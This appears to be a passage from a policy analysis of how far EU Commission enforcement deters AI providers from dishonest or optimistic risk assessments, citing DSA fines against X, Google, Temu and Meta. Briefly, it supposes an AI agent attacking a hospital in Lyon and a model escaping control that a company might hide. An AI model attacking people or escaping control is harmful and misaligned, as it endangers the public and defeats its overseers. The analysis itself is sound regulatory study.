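Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the US government objects to the EU's rules for technology companies. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) describes the Digital Services Act as under fierce attack in the United States. When the Commission fined X, the Associated Press wrote that the decision risked rekindling tensions with Washington over free speech (PBS, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, 2025). The Commission fined Google in July 2026 even as President Trump threatened retaliation (McNeil, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*, 2026).

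So American pressure has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies, though it may have delayed the fines or made them smaller. The Commission fined X almost 17 months after issuing preliminary findings, and Google after 16 months. For the Chinese retailers AliExpress and Temu, it took 13 and 10 months. Four cases are too few to show that Washington's objections caused the longer delays for American companies. The cases also differed in difficulty, since judging how Google ranks its own services is probably harder than finding illegal products on Temu.

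A request to take a model off the market would be a much bigger political step than a fine. It would stop an American company's sales in 27 countries and annoy European users and businesses. Washington would be in a weaker position to complain because in June it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on short notice over a security concern, but it might complain anyway.

Pressure on the Commission can affect a provider's decisions even if the Commission never gives in. A company deciding today whether to rate a risk as acceptable has to guess what the Commission will do in two years. If it thinks there is a fair chance that a trade dispute will get in the way, it will consider enforcement less likely. The Commission could correct that estimate only by taking a case against a large American AI company through to the end.

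### Staying out of the EU

A provider can also avoid the Commission's powers by not offering a model in the EU, though it would lose its sales there. This limits what the threat of market removal can achieve, because a company whose model is removed loses at most those same sales.

Leaving the EU entirely would be expensive. ChatGPT alone has 159.1 million monthly users there, by OpenAI's own count. Holding back one model is much cheaper, because customers can keep using the company's older ones. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The main dispute then was about data protection, since Chapter V of the AI Act did not yet apply. It is hard to tell whether companies now hold back models because of the Act. The Commission declined to comment when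 journalists asked about particular model versions and their availability in the EU, according to etailment.

Staying out of the EU market isn't always bad for safety. A company that would otherwise have understated a danger may decide that entering isn't worth the trouble, which keeps the model away from European customers. A company might also release a model elsewhere first and bring it to the EU six months later, when people know more about its faults. But a model that isn't sold in the EU can still harm people there. An agent running on American servers can attack a hospital in Lyon, and the Commission would no longer have its most direct means of asking what the provider knew about the risk.

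Holding models back may also make the Commission hesitate to use its powers against the providers that did release theirs in the EU, if European companies complain that they can't get the best models. That would lower p for those providers too.

### The case that the threat is enough

When the threat includes lost sales, a chance of about one in ten that the Commission will catch a company can be enough to deter it from a dishonest assessment, and a manager can't be sure that the chance is lower. An employee might use the whistleblower tool, a rival might notice something, or researchers might publish evidence, as they did about the attack on RubyGems. A bad test result also becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn about it.

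A misleading answer is punishable in itself, so a provider that hides a failed test could be punished if the Commission finds a single email revealing it, even if nobody can prove that the model is dangerous.

Companies also respond to threats well before they are fined. TikTok suspended its programme within two days. Google had already proposed and started testing changes before the Commission fined it, and etailment reported further changes to its search results in September. On 30 November 2026 the Commission announced that Meta would let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. TechCentral.ie estimated that Meta could have been fined more than €12 billion.

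The published cases also make deterrence look weaker than it is, because they involve the companies that the threat did not stop. A platform that improved its risk assessment because it feared a fine doesn't appear on the Commission's list, and there may be many such platforms.

### The case that it isn't

The platforms had stronger reasons to be careful than AI providers have. They faced higher maximum fines, daily penalties, yearly audits and a Commission that could check many of their claims by using their websites. Temu and AliExpress still produced risk assessments that the Commission found inadequate. Six months after fining Temu, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's efforts to reduce the risk were also inadequate, partly because it often didn't check the safety reports it required from sellers (Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The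 Digital Services Act* (2026)).

Google's record also suggests that a very profitable company can treat fines as a business expense. According to Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act*, the July fines were Google's fifth and sixth EU competition penalties, bringing the total to €10.38 billion over nearly two decades. The cases concerned different conduct, so they don't prove that the earlier fines had no effect.

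AI companies also have more to gain by moving fast. If a provider believes that a rival will release an equally capable model next month, a careful assessment that takes three months may cost it far more than €100 million. The provider can understate a risk without writing anything false. It can choose easy tests, stop testing when the results look good, and set its limits for acceptable risk just above those results. Each choice is defensible, so the Commission would struggle to prove negligence.

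### Which dishonest assessments the threat can reach

The threat is probably strong enough to deter plain lies, such as reporting a test that nobody ran or leaving out a model's escape that dozens of employees know about. The evidence exists, somebody may pass it on, and the Commission could prove the lie without settling a scientific dispute. Most companies would also gain little from lying compared with the damage to their reputation.

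The threat is probably too weak to deter optimistic assessments. By early December 2026 the Commission had no publicly known test of its own to check a provider's results against, and the unit that would run one has about 40 people. Past enforcement against platforms suggests a fine of well under 1% of turnover after about two years. Any estimate of the chance that the Commission would detect and prove an optimistic assessment in time is a guess, but a chance as high as 17% would be surprising. Optimistic assessments matter most for the newest models, because their risks are the hardest to measure and leave the most room for optimism.

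Larger fines would help, but the TikTok Lite case suggests that faster action would help more. A provider whose safety report is missing or clearly inadequate could lose money within days if the Commission threatened to keep the new version off the market until it received an adequate report. The interim measures in the procedural regulation would allow this in urgent cases, if the Commission can defend their legal basis in court.
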